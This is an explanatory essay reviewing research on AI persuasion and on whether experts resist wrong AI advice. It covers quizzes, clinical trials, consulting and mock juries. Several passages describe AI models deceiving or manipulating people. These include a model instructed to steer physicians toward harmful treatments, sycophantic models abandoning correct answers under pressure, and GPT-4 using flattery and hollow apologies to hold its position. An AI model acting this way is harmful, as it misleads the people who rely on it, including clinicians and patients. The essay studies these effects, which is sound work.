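Quiz takers did not commit to an answer before the chat, so these percentages are not switch rates, and the first column includes everyone who would have chosen the right answer anyway. People working alone got about 80% of these questions right, compared with 94% when Claude argued for the right answer and 60% when it argued for the wrong one. If nobody moved away from the answer Claude recommended, then out of every 100 people, Claude won over about 14 of the 20 who would have been wrong (70%) and about 20 of the 80 who would have been right (25%). That implies a truth advantage of roughly 45 points,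 a rough estimate from group averages but far above the 10 points in the other study.

The results probably differ mainly because the quiz takers knew more about their questions. Many of the wrong options were also inventions that few people would believe. One question asked whether Edvard Munch is famous for *The Scream* or *The Ballet of the Swan*, a painting that doesn't exist. A quiz taker who has seen *The Scream* can reject a false argument from memory. Jones and colleagues chose puzzles that people tend to get wrong, such as the one about the balloon, so intuition often favored the false argument over the true one. The quiz takers also had money at stake, which may have made them more careful.

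The quiz takers grew harder to mislead as the quiz went on. At the first question, Claude was about 13 points more persuasive than the human persuaders. This lead shrank by about one point per question, as Claude became less persuasive and the humans did not. Claude's success rate fell by 1.6 points per question when it argued for a wrong answer and by a statistically insignificant 0.5 points when it argued for a right one.

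In a study by Liu and colleagues, some quiz takers stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it. After such an experience, quiz takers chose Claude's answer 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% before. Some of that drop could arise because stubborn people are more likely to have the experience. But stubbornness would produce a similar drop with human persuaders, and there the figure fell only from 60.0% to 59.1%. It seems that people who know some of the answers can use them to check a model, even if nobody tells them when it is wrong. The students without feedback had far less reliable knowledge to use as a check.

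### Are models better persuaders than people?

In Experiment 4, Jones and colleagues had some people talk with another participant instead of the model. People chose the advisor's assigned answer in 83% of conversations with the model, now GPT-5, and in 65% of those with a human advisor. These figures include conversations in which the person and the advisor agreed from the start. Among first conversations that began with a disagreement, the model won 83% and the human advisors won 50%.

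The human advisors were much better at arguing for right answers than for wrong ones. They won 65% of the final disagreements when they had to argue for the right answer and 33% when they had to argue for the wrong one. The model won 78% and 63%, a gap that fell just short of statistical significance. The human advisors did worst, winning only 26% of the time, when they had to argue for a wrong answer after choosing the right one themselves. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may find it hard to argue well for something they believe is false. Listeners may therefore get a clue from a human liar that they don't get from a model.

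*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people who persuade for a living or at a high competitive level, which neither earlier study did. It covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of its four studies, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a leading AI model, and rated it again. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic. Compared with that group, the AI models moved opinion by about 13 points toward the position they argued for.

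| Human persuaders | Opinion moved, compared with the control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random lay people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament of 1,154 lay people | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters chose the issues by vote, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. None of the 275 people who argued in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders. In the fourth study, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that used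 to raise money for the charity increased donations by about 7 pence per person, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by about 21 pence.

Changing someone's political opinion is different from winning a factual dispute. A question about what the government should do may have no right answer, so a person who moves 13 points toward the AI's position hasn't necessarily made a mistake, and nobody can calculate a truth advantage. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the effect of the human persuaders. The results still show how much persuasive skill a model can bring to a conversation, whichever side it argues for.

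### Why the models won

The most direct evidence comes from an attempt to help the debaters catch up with the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of them a coaching tool for two four-hour sessions. They could practice against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

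Holding the AI to roughly human length and speed had a larger effect, eliminating its lead over the coached debaters. In the main comparison, its messages had averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage comes from how much information it can fit into a conversation. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Accuracy seemed to matter little, since accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

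That explanation is plausible but incomplete. The reported increase implies that the coached debaters made about five claims per conversation, fewer than half as many as the slowed-down AI, yet they persuaded people just as well. Slowing the AI changed both the length and the speed of its messages, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

Confident wording is another possible explanation, but the evidence conflicts. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used more words such as "absolutely" and "completely" than the human persuaders did, and that this could account for a small part of its lead. In Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations, the AI used fewer such words than people did. In the student experiments, Jones and colleagues found that flattery in a model's first message predicted success better than any other tactic they coded. However, they did not assign flattery at random,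 so it may not have caused the success.

Knowing that the advisor was an AI did not protect people from being persuaded. In the quiz study, 91% of those who chatted with Claude realized it was an AI. About half of those with a human partner wrongly thought they were talking to an AI, and they followed their partner's advice about as often as the rest of that group.

### When a conversation helps

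Together, the experiments suggest that arguing with a model can make a person's answers more or less accurate, depending on what she knows and how often the model is right. Let a again be the switch rate when the model is right and b the switch rate when it is wrong. On questions with two options, disagreements improve a person's accuracy on average if the model is right in more than a fraction b/(a + b) of them.

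For the unsure students in Experiment 1, a was 0.76 and b was 0.82, so they gained only if the model was right in more than 52% of disagreements. This was slightly worse than always deferring, which has a threshold of 50%. For the more confident students in the early conversations of Experiment 3 without feedback, a was 0.81 and b was 0.48, which gives a threshold of 37%. Those who saw only the model's answer needed it to be right 56% of the time. Confident students therefore benefited more from a conversation than from a bare answer, even though the conversation misled them more often when the model was wrong.

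This is reassuring when a model gives its honest opinion and is usually right. It offers less protection when the model is wrong about a particular kind of case, or when someone has instructed it to mislead. People then need feedback that reveals the model's errors on that same kind of case, since a good record elsewhere makes them more likely to give way. Greater persuasive skill may not help people tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. If both persuade equally well in factual disputes too, a model that makes more claims will raise a and b together.

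The nurse has some of what protected people in these experiments. She feels sure, and she has seen many patients like this one. But she can't put her reasons into words, so she has little chance of exposing a weak argument in conversation. The experiments tested students and quiz takers, so they can't show whether professional experience would make up for that.

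## Does professional knowledge protect a person from a wrong argument?

Even physicians working in their own field are easy to steer wrong when a model has instructions to mislead them. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026), 225 physicians from 42 countries, all with expertise in neurocritical care, worked through anonymized cases from that field, which deals with life-threatening injuries and diseases of the brain. They chose diagnoses and treatments one step at a time with help from an AI model. They did not know that the model had two sets of instructions, one to steer them toward the correct option and the other toward a harmful one, as determined by a consensus of experts. Every physician worked under both sets, and together they made 2,485 decisions.

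| | Model instructed to help | Model instructed to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |

More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected. Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with the misleading model, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians said they suspected the model was systematically steering them.

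Physicians had a model's help in both conditions, so the drop from 83% to 25% probably overstates how much worse they did with the misleading model than they would have done alone. The result about experience compares more experienced physicians with less experienced ones, not with laypeople, who might have done even worse.

### From deliberate deception to ordinary errors

The 49% applies only when a model is trying to mislead. If a model did so in one case out of a hundred, the overall rate of harmful decisions would rise by about half a percentage point. Ordinary errors may be easier to catch, because a model that is wrong without trying to mislead doesn't choose the error a physician is most likely to accept, and it may change its answer when she mentions a finding that doesn't fit. But ordinary errors tend to occur in hard cases, where she is less likely to know the answer. An adversarial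 experiment can't show which of these effects is larger.

This experiment is relevant to rules that rely on a person having the final say. The physicians had the final say on every decision, and with the misleading model they chose the harmful option about half the time.

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested conditions closer to ordinary use. They gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to work through six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

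Physicians who received only error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received some flawed ones. They named the right diagnosis as their top choice in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1%. These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the second group must have named the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice. The flawed advice would then have made them miss the right diagnosis about three times in ten, which is a serious loss, though they still reached it in most of these cases.

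The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show whether physicians with flawed recommendations would have done better alone. It also can't show whether the course helped because, as Bihorac (2026) points out in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?*, everyone took it.

Other studies of wrong advice have found smaller losses. Bihorac describes a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which 457 US clinicians assessed cases of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI model. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiogram software that had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in a tenth of cases.

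*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists examined lung tissue with and without an AI system. Out of 5,264 readings, the system helped them correct a wrong diagnosis in 477, while they went from a right diagnosis to a wrong one in 32. They clearly adopted the AI's error in only 12 of those 32. By these counts, their accuracy rose from about 83% to 91%. However, the number of right diagnoses lost depends on both how often the AI was wrong and how often pathologists followed it when it was. If the AI was rarely wrong, few would be lost even if pathologists always followed it.

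### Deference without an argument

Experts can defer to a wrong answer that comes with no argument. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right on 82.3% of the mammograms when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

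When the suggestions were right, experience made hardly any difference to the radiologists' accuracy. When they were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still misread over half of the images. Some of the gap in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions may reflect help from the right ones. The radiologists weren't given a fluent explanation, so that can't have caused the gap.

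This differs from the student experiments, in which a single line naming the other answer changed few confident students' minds and a conversation changed many more. The students had no reason to think the line came from a good source. A radiologist who believes a suggestion comes from a specialized system may treat it like a reading from a reliable colleague, which is sensible if the system is usually reliable. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, which *Augmentation or erosion?* also reviews, screening with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Radiologists can therefore do better overall with a good system and still be vulnerable to its mistakes.

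### When patients contradict the model

A physician who can't tell from a single case that a model is wrong might learn it from her patients' outcomes. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians, who averaged 13 years of experience in the first and 11 in the second. Each physician imagined treating 60 patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

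| | Experiment 1: useful drug | Experiment 2: useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients who received the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients who received the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Judged effectiveness in "highly sensitive" patients (0–100) | 70 | 68 |
| Judged effectiveness in "low sensitivity" patients (0–100) | 51 | 47 |
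| Correct judgment for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' own decisions made the labels look accurate. Because they gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, about 65% of that group would have recovered, compared with about 48% of the other. To notice that the labels were wrong, a physician had to compare only the treated patients in each group. On average, she had treated about 27 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 others, all with the same 70% chance of recovery, so she had a fair amount of evidence that the labels meant nothing.

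In the second experiment, physicians also judged that a useless drug worked. Their ratings for the "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Some physicians may have reported that percentage without considering how many patients would have recovered without the drug. But that wouldn't explain why the ratings were about 20 points lower for patients with the other label.

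Students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues became warier of a model after feedback on just four answers. The physicians in the study by Vinas and colleagues saw 60 outcomes, but no single outcome could prove a label wrong, since a patient with low sensitivity may still recover. To learn much from such outcomes, a physician would need a tally of them, which a hospital could keep for her.

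The experiments have limits. Vinas and colleagues used an invented disease to keep prior knowledge from affecting the results, so the physicians could not draw on what they knew about real diseases. The researchers relied on the participants' own word and the recruitment platform's filter to confirm that they were physicians. They also didn't tell the physicians whether anyone had tested the AI system, and they acknowledge that following the system may have been a reasonable response to that uncertainty. But the physicians also misjudged how well the drug had worked after seeing the results themselves. Their medical training alone did not enable them to notice that the outcomes contradicted the labels.

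### When physicians waste good advice

Physicians can also fail to benefit from a model that outperforms them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. All could use their normal reference tools, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. Graders scored their possible diagnoses, the evidence they gave for and against each, their final diagnosis and their proposed next steps.

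The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Experience mattered little here too. Access to GPT-4 raised scores by an estimated 0.5 percentage points for fully trained physicians and 3 points for those still in training, and neither gain was distinguishable from zero.

The study can't show whether the physicians saw the right answers and rejected them, which would be under-reliance. They didn't record an answer before consulting GPT-4, so nobody can calculate a switch rate, and some may never have seen an answer as good as the ones that scored 92%. Goh and colleagues had refined the prompt for those answers over several rounds, whereas the physicians wrote their own prompts, and 13 of the 25 who had access had never used the tool before or had used it less than once a month. Goh and colleagues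 suggest that better prompts might explain part of the gap.

Physicians with a model have done better in later trials, several of which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes. In a second trial by Goh's group, physicians who used GPT-4 made better decisions about managing patients, though they took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians working with AI outperformed those with conventional resources, whether the AI or the physician gave the first opinion. Bihorac reports average scores of 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the physician did, a difference that was not statistically significant. A meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues also found that clinicians do better on average on several measures of diagnosis when they use a language model, although the size of the benefit varies and the studies carry a substantial risk of bias.

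Goh and colleagues' finding of no benefit therefore no longer describes the evidence as a whole. But neither of the two later trials showed that physicians working with AI did reliably better than the AI alone.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found both kinds of error in the same physicians. The accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with a model's help. Their judgment of whether the model's cited sources supported its answer strongly predicted whether they followed that answer.

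| Physicians' view of the cited sources | Switched to a right answer after starting out wrong | Gave up a right answer against wrong advice | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None supports the model's answer | 34% | 8% | 26 points |
| At least one supports it | 77% | 65% | 12 points |

Physicians rejected most good advice that seemed unsupported and accepted most bad advice that seemed supported. They were more likely to give way when sources appeared to support an answer, but no better at telling when they should. Giving way more often may still have been worthwhile if supported answers were usually right. Under the formula for when disagreements improve a person's accuracy, the model had to be right in more than 46% of disagreements when its answer seemed supported, compared with 19% when it didn't. The sources may not have caused the whole difference in how often physicians gave way,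 because a physician who already finds an answer convincing may be quicker to judge that a source supports it.

### When expertise helps

The best evidence that expertise protects people comes from dermatology. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 lay people to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles in photographs. An AI system gave a verdict on each photograph, and some participants also saw a written explanation from a language model. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1 percentage points among people who saw the explanation and by 14.6 points among those who saw only the verdict and the system's confidence. In a second experiment, 153 primary care physicians diagnosed a range of skin diseases, and wrong verdicts barely changed their accuracy, with or without an explanation. In *The Persuasively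 Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia DBMI, Xu's department, Xu explains that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while people with less experience may treat the explanation itself as evidence.

That account is plausible, but the physicians had little accuracy to lose. Their task was much harder than the lay people's, and they put the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases before seeing the AI's verdict. A physician who switches from one wrong diagnosis to another loses no accuracy, so the accuracy figures would look the same whether she resisted the AI's error or adopted it.

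The physicians also made limited use of good advice. The AI was right in about 79% of the cases, but with its help they put the right disease first in only about 33%. They listed it in their top three in about 60%, so many of them probably added the AI's answer to their list without preferring it to their own. Some of their resistance to wrong advice may have been a general reluctance to defer to the AI, which would have protected them from its errors but also made them miss many right answers.

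Xu and colleagues tried to control for the difference in difficulty by giving 320 medical students the same task as the physicians. They called participants "deferential" if they were right only on cases the AI also got right. After statistical adjustment, the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians. But this measure also counts people who ignore the AI and don't know the answers to the cases it gets wrong. Physicians who know more will get more of those cases right, even if they are no better at resisting advice.

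Expertise is most likely to help, then, when the expert could have solved the case without the model, and a general qualification is a poor substitute for that ability. The physicians treating an invented disease had no relevant knowledge, and the primary care physicians knew little about the rarer skin diseases. The neurocritical care experiment shows that knowing the field may still not be enough if a model keeps steering the conversation toward a harmful choice.

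An expert's confidence is useful only if it tracks her accuracy. Before the primary care physicians saw any AI advice, their confidence had almost no detectable relation to whether their diagnoses were right (a correlation of 0.08), so telling them to keep their diagnoses when they felt sure would have done little good. Confidence can be even less informative after a physician sees the model's advice. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), a pilot study with general practitioners, wrong advice about skin lesions reduced correct diagnoses by 24 percentage points and raised the physicians' confidence by 5.7.

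An expert's knowledge can protect her only if she has time to use it. In Goh and colleagues' first trial, physicians with GPT-4 spent a median of almost nine minutes on each case. A physician in a busy clinic may have much less. Neither that trial nor the one with planted errors varied the time limit, so we can't tell from them how much more time would have helped. Over longer periods, relying on AI may weaken an expert's knowledge. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study of endoscopists who looked for adenomas, growths in the colon that can become cancerous. After AI became routine, the rate at which they found adenomas without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study compared results before and after the change, so something other than AI may have caused the decline.

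Some errors are also much easier to check. Bihorac describes one that Qazi and colleagues planted. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse during the day, and her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The flawed recommendation was a diagnosis of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a different and usually fatal disease, and it cited results from an electromyogram, a test of the muscles' electrical activity. A physician could catch this error by rereading the case, which included no electromyogram results and listed antibodies that pointed to myasthenia gravis. A radiologist who doubts a suggestion about a mammogram can only go back to the image, and the disagreement is about how to read that image.

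The nurse's case is closer to the radiologist's. Her experience would help her spot a false reading or a missing test. But if the model is wrong because the chart doesn't yet show what she has sensed, she can check all four of the model's reasons and find no mistake.

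## What happens when the person refuses to give way?

If the nurse tells the model that she still thinks the man is getting worse, it may defend its answer or drop it, and she needs to know whether either response is evidence about his condition. If she overrules the model, the doctor she wakes, the man's family and perhaps a jury will also judge her decision, and they may learn that the model disagreed with her.

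Many people don't argue back much. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some people they were talking to an AI chatbot and others that they were talking to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies, with instructions to argue against the person's initial position. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more often persuaded. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, and many thought its position was fixed in advance, so they probably saw little point in arguing.

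The effect may not carry over to factual disputes, since Liu and colleagues' quiz takers were no easier to persuade when they mistook a human partner for an AI. In any case, many models give in very easily, so the belief that they can't be persuaded is wrong. However, the best-known study of professionals who challenged a model found that it did not give in easily.

### When the model keeps arguing

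In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Randazzo, Kellogg, Lifshitz and colleagues studied 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). The consultants used GPT-4 to analyze a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts, about 60 per consultant, and classified the persuasive tactics in the model's replies. Walsh summarizes the study for MIT's business school in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*.

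When a consultant questioned a recommendation, the model first added statistics and other information to support it. If the consultant kept pushing, the model apologized, flattered the consultant and gave new assurances of effort and openness, but kept its conclusion. Under further questioning, it used a wider range of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the consultant. Some of the apologies conceded very little. In one, the model apologized for the confusion and then noted that the consultant hadn't provided any financial data.

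The extra information may be the most effective of these responses. Hackenburg and colleagues traced much of AI's persuasive advantage to how quickly it can supply information. Each new figure also gives a skeptic more to check. If a reply contains ten figures and the consultant has time to check two, each round of questioning leaves her with eight more unverified. The researchers therefore advise people to check facts outside the chat.

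The study is limited evidence that challenging a model makes it more stubborn, because it was observational. The consultants decided for themselves when and how often to object, and a consultant who got a concession had little reason to continue. The longest arguments would therefore be the ones in which the model held out, even if objections had no effect on its stubbornness. To rule this out, researchers would have to assign the number and strength of challenges at random.

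Many of the consultants' challenges also asked the model to clarify or justify its answer, and a justification is a reasonable reply to that. Stephen Downes, who writes about educational technology, similarly objects that models imitate how people respond when asked to validate an answer. He doubts that the business case had a correct answer, and without one, nobody can say whether the model should have backed down. He also points out that the study used OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023, now a very old model.

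Accounts differ on the number of participants. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives it as 244. The 72 reported elsewhere may be the consultants who tried to check the model's output, in which case fewer than a third of the group challenged it. Randazzo says that people accept the output because the model persuades them or wears them down. That is plausible, but a switch rate can't be calculated from a log of prompts, because the log doesn't record what each consultant believed before asking.

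### When the model gives in

In *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025), models often gave in when a user challenged their answers, including when they had been right. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions on common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects. Kim and Khashabi then challenged each answer with a different one, which came from another model but was presented as the user's. The model's first answer was right in about half of the cases, and the challenge was right in the rest.

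For comparison, the researchers showed each model its own answer and the rival answer side by side and asked it to choose the more accurate one. The table gives averages for the eight models.

| How the model received the rival answer | Adopted it when its own answer was right | Adopted it when its own answer was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side with its own answer | 31% | 56% | 25 points |
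| As a challenge with full reasoning | 45% | 66% | 21 points |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 43% | 65% | 22 points |
| "The answer should be C." | 76% | 93% | 17 points |

The last column measures how much more readily a model gives way when the user is right, which is a truth advantage with the roles reversed. It is largest when the model compares the two answers side by side. Seven of the eight models were more likely to adopt the same argument when it came as a challenge from the user. The exception was GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model.

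A flat assertion persuaded the models most often, although it gave only the letter of a rival answer and no reasons. Kim and Khashabi also tried a formal challenge that gave only the letter, but asked the model to assess that answer and reminded it to consider its earlier analysis. The models adopted the rival answer 85% of the time after the flat assertion and 24% of the time after the formal challenge. For DeepSeek V3, the figures were 83% and 8%. The reminder may account for part of the gap.

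These users were simulated, and Kim and Khashabi caution that small changes in wording can change the results. Other tests suggest that later models have the same problem. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested how models respond to correct and misleading persuasion over several turns, and found a trend toward more sycophancy in newer models. In 2026, University of Arizona researchers assessed seven models and found weaknesses that may go unnoticed in one-off interactions (*Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*).

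### When the model hears that an expert disagrees

Models may also give way because of who supposedly disagrees with them. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) asked four models yes-or-no questions and told them how friends, human experts or other language models had supposedly answered, without giving reasons. The researchers chose at random whether the reported answer was right. The next table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer after being told that nine others had all given it.

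| Type of question | Nine human experts | Nine other models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 37% | 16% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39% | 16% |
| Moral judgment | 64% | 39% |

Nine friends had about as much influence as nine other models. The models got between 4% and 12% of the factual questions wrong without hearing from anyone, so some of these answers would have been wrong anyway. That can't explain the difference between the columns, because the questions were the same.

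In a second experiment, each model was told that one person and one other model had given opposite answers. When the person was an expert, the models changed their original answer on only about 7% of the factual questions and 13% of the moral ones. When they did change it, they switched to the expert's answer 91% of the time on reading comprehension, 95% on reasoning and 81% on moral judgment. When the person was a friend, the models switched to the other model's answer more often.

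Giving experts extra weight is sensible because real experts are usually right more often than friends. The models couldn't have known that these experts were right only half the time. But a model usually can't verify a claim to expertise, so anyone who types "I am a specialist" may get more agreement than their argument deserves. The effect of labels also varies. In the clinical test described earlier, the model usually favored the AI's answer over the physician's.

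### How models can be both stubborn and compliant

The form of the challenge probably explains much of the difference between the BCG study and the later experiments. A consultant who asks "How did you get that figure?" prompts the model to defend its answer without offering another, while a user who writes "The answer should be C" gives it one to adopt. The tasks also differed. A business case contains some evidence for several brands, so a model can keep finding support for its first recommendation. On a multiple-choice test, it can give way just by choosing a different letter.

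Models also differ. The flat assertion persuaded GPT-4.1 64% of the time and Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model from Meta, 98% of the time. Bajaj and Tiganj suggest that training may reward models for going along with whatever is in the context, including supposed expert opinion. Lifshitz, one of the BCG researchers, thinks that GPT-4's design favors "adoption and stickiness". Training that rewards replies users like could produce both behaviors, since users may like a confident defense in one conversation and agreement in another. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

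The models in Kim and Khashabi's study seldom apologized when they gave in. Instead, they distorted or discarded their original reasoning to fit the user's answer. A model can also apologize without conceding anything.

The quality of the user's argument has some influence on whether the model gives way. In a sample of 319 challenges with full reasoning, another model scored both sides' arguments out of 25. On average, the reasoning in successful challenges scored 0.9 points higher than the model's original argument, and the reasoning in failed challenges scored 2.6 points lower. But the models gave in most often to a challenge that contained no reasoning.

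### What a concession is worth

A person learns little when a model gives in to pressure. Suppose she thinks she and the model are equally likely to be right, as they were in Kim and Khashabi's experiment. She writes "The answer should be C", and the model agrees. On average, the models in the experiment agreed 93% of the time when the user was right and 76% when the user was wrong. By Bayes' rule, the chance that she is right rises from 50% to only 55%. With Llama 4 Scout, which agreed in nearly every case, it rises to 51%.

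If the model doesn't adopt her answer, she learns more. With the same figures, the chance that she is right falls from 50% to 23%, because models that give in so easily rarely resist a user who is right. A person who pushes hard and still meets resistance should take it seriously if the model usually gives in. The inference doesn't work for a model that always defends its first answer.

Pressure can also make a model abandon right answers so often that it loses its advantage over a less accurate person. In the earlier example, the nurse is right 70% of the time and the model 90%, so the model is right in 79% of their disagreements. Suppose she responds to every disagreement by asserting her own answer, and the hospital uses whatever answer the model gives next. If the model gives in as often as those in the experiment did, that answer will be right in only 38% of disagreements. If the model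 instead compares the two answers side by side, it will be right in 66%, still below the 79% it would get by keeping its first answer. These rates come from multiple-choice questions chosen because models disagreed about them, so they may not hold on a ward.

Kim and Khashabi recommend asking the model to evaluate both answers in a new session. If the user started with a 50% chance of being right, that chance would rise to 75% if GPT-4.1 picked the user's answer in a side-by-side comparison, but only to 64% if it accepted the answer after a flat assertion. The nurse could go further and leave out her conclusion. If she starts a new conversation, adds only that the man's skin is clammy, and the model now rates him as deteriorating, she knows it isn't just agreeing with her. If she writes that she has twenty years' experience and feels sure, the same change could be due to her title or her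 insistence.

### What jurors think of a doctor who overrules AI

A physician who overrules a model may have to defend the decision in court. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes experiments by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI*. Mock jurors considered a malpractice suit against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a CT scan, either a brain bleed in a patient who suffered irreversible brain damage or lung cancer in a patient who died. The researchers varied whether an AI system had flagged the abnormality or had also missed it.

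When the AI had flagged the abnormality the radiologist missed, 72.9% of the jurors sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case. Jurors were less likely to do so when the AI had missed it too. These percentages alone don't measure the effect of the AI's disagreement, because some jurors would have blamed a radiologist for missing a bleed even without an AI.

Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they had data on the AI's error rate. Such data should matter because a juror sees only a case in which the flag was correct and a patient came to harm, not the false alarms that radiologists rightly dismissed. Suppose that one scan in 100 shows a bleed, and that an AI system flags 90% of the scans with a bleed and 5% of those without. Out of 10,000 scans, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 495. A radiologist who dismissed every flag without looking at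 the scans would be right about 85% of the time.

Jurors may also read the disagreement as a sign of carelessness. *AI Persuasion, Bayesian Attribution, and Career Concerns of Decision-Makers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons an AI and a person may disagree. The AI may have detected something the person overlooked, or the two may have interpreted the same thing differently. In the paper's theoretical model, the AI is more persuasive when the person has overlooked something. If jurors reason similarly, they may assume the radiologist never saw the spot on the scan, although she may have seen it and judged it harmless.

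In an earlier experiment, from 2021, the legal scholars Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer had 2,000 US adults judge a physician whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either standard or nonstandard care, and the physician had accepted or rejected its recommendation. When the AI recommended standard care, people judged the physician less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended nonstandard care, they did not judge the physician less harshly for rejecting the advice and giving standard care.

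Both experiments give physicians some reason to go along with AI, but neither used real trials, and Bettelheim reports that courts have set few precedents on AI and malpractice. Bernstein worries about "defensive medicine", in which physicians order extra scans and tests for fear of a lawsuit. Some of those tests would be worth doing. If 15% of flags are correct, as in the made-up example, a second look at a possible brain bleed is probably justified even when the radiologist doubts that there is one. Follow-up is harder to justify when it is invasive or the condition is minor. Bernstein and colleagues also found that double-checking AI results could reduce a physician's legal risk, if she has time.

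Unlike the radiologist, the nurse wants to overrule an all-clear. She is unlikely to be sued for waking the doctor unnecessarily. If she says nothing and the man dies, the model's mistaken all-clear might make a jury more lenient toward her, as it did for radiologists whose AI had missed the same abnormality. Fear of liability may therefore encourage a radiologist to follow an AI's alarm but give a nurse too little reason to challenge an all-clear.

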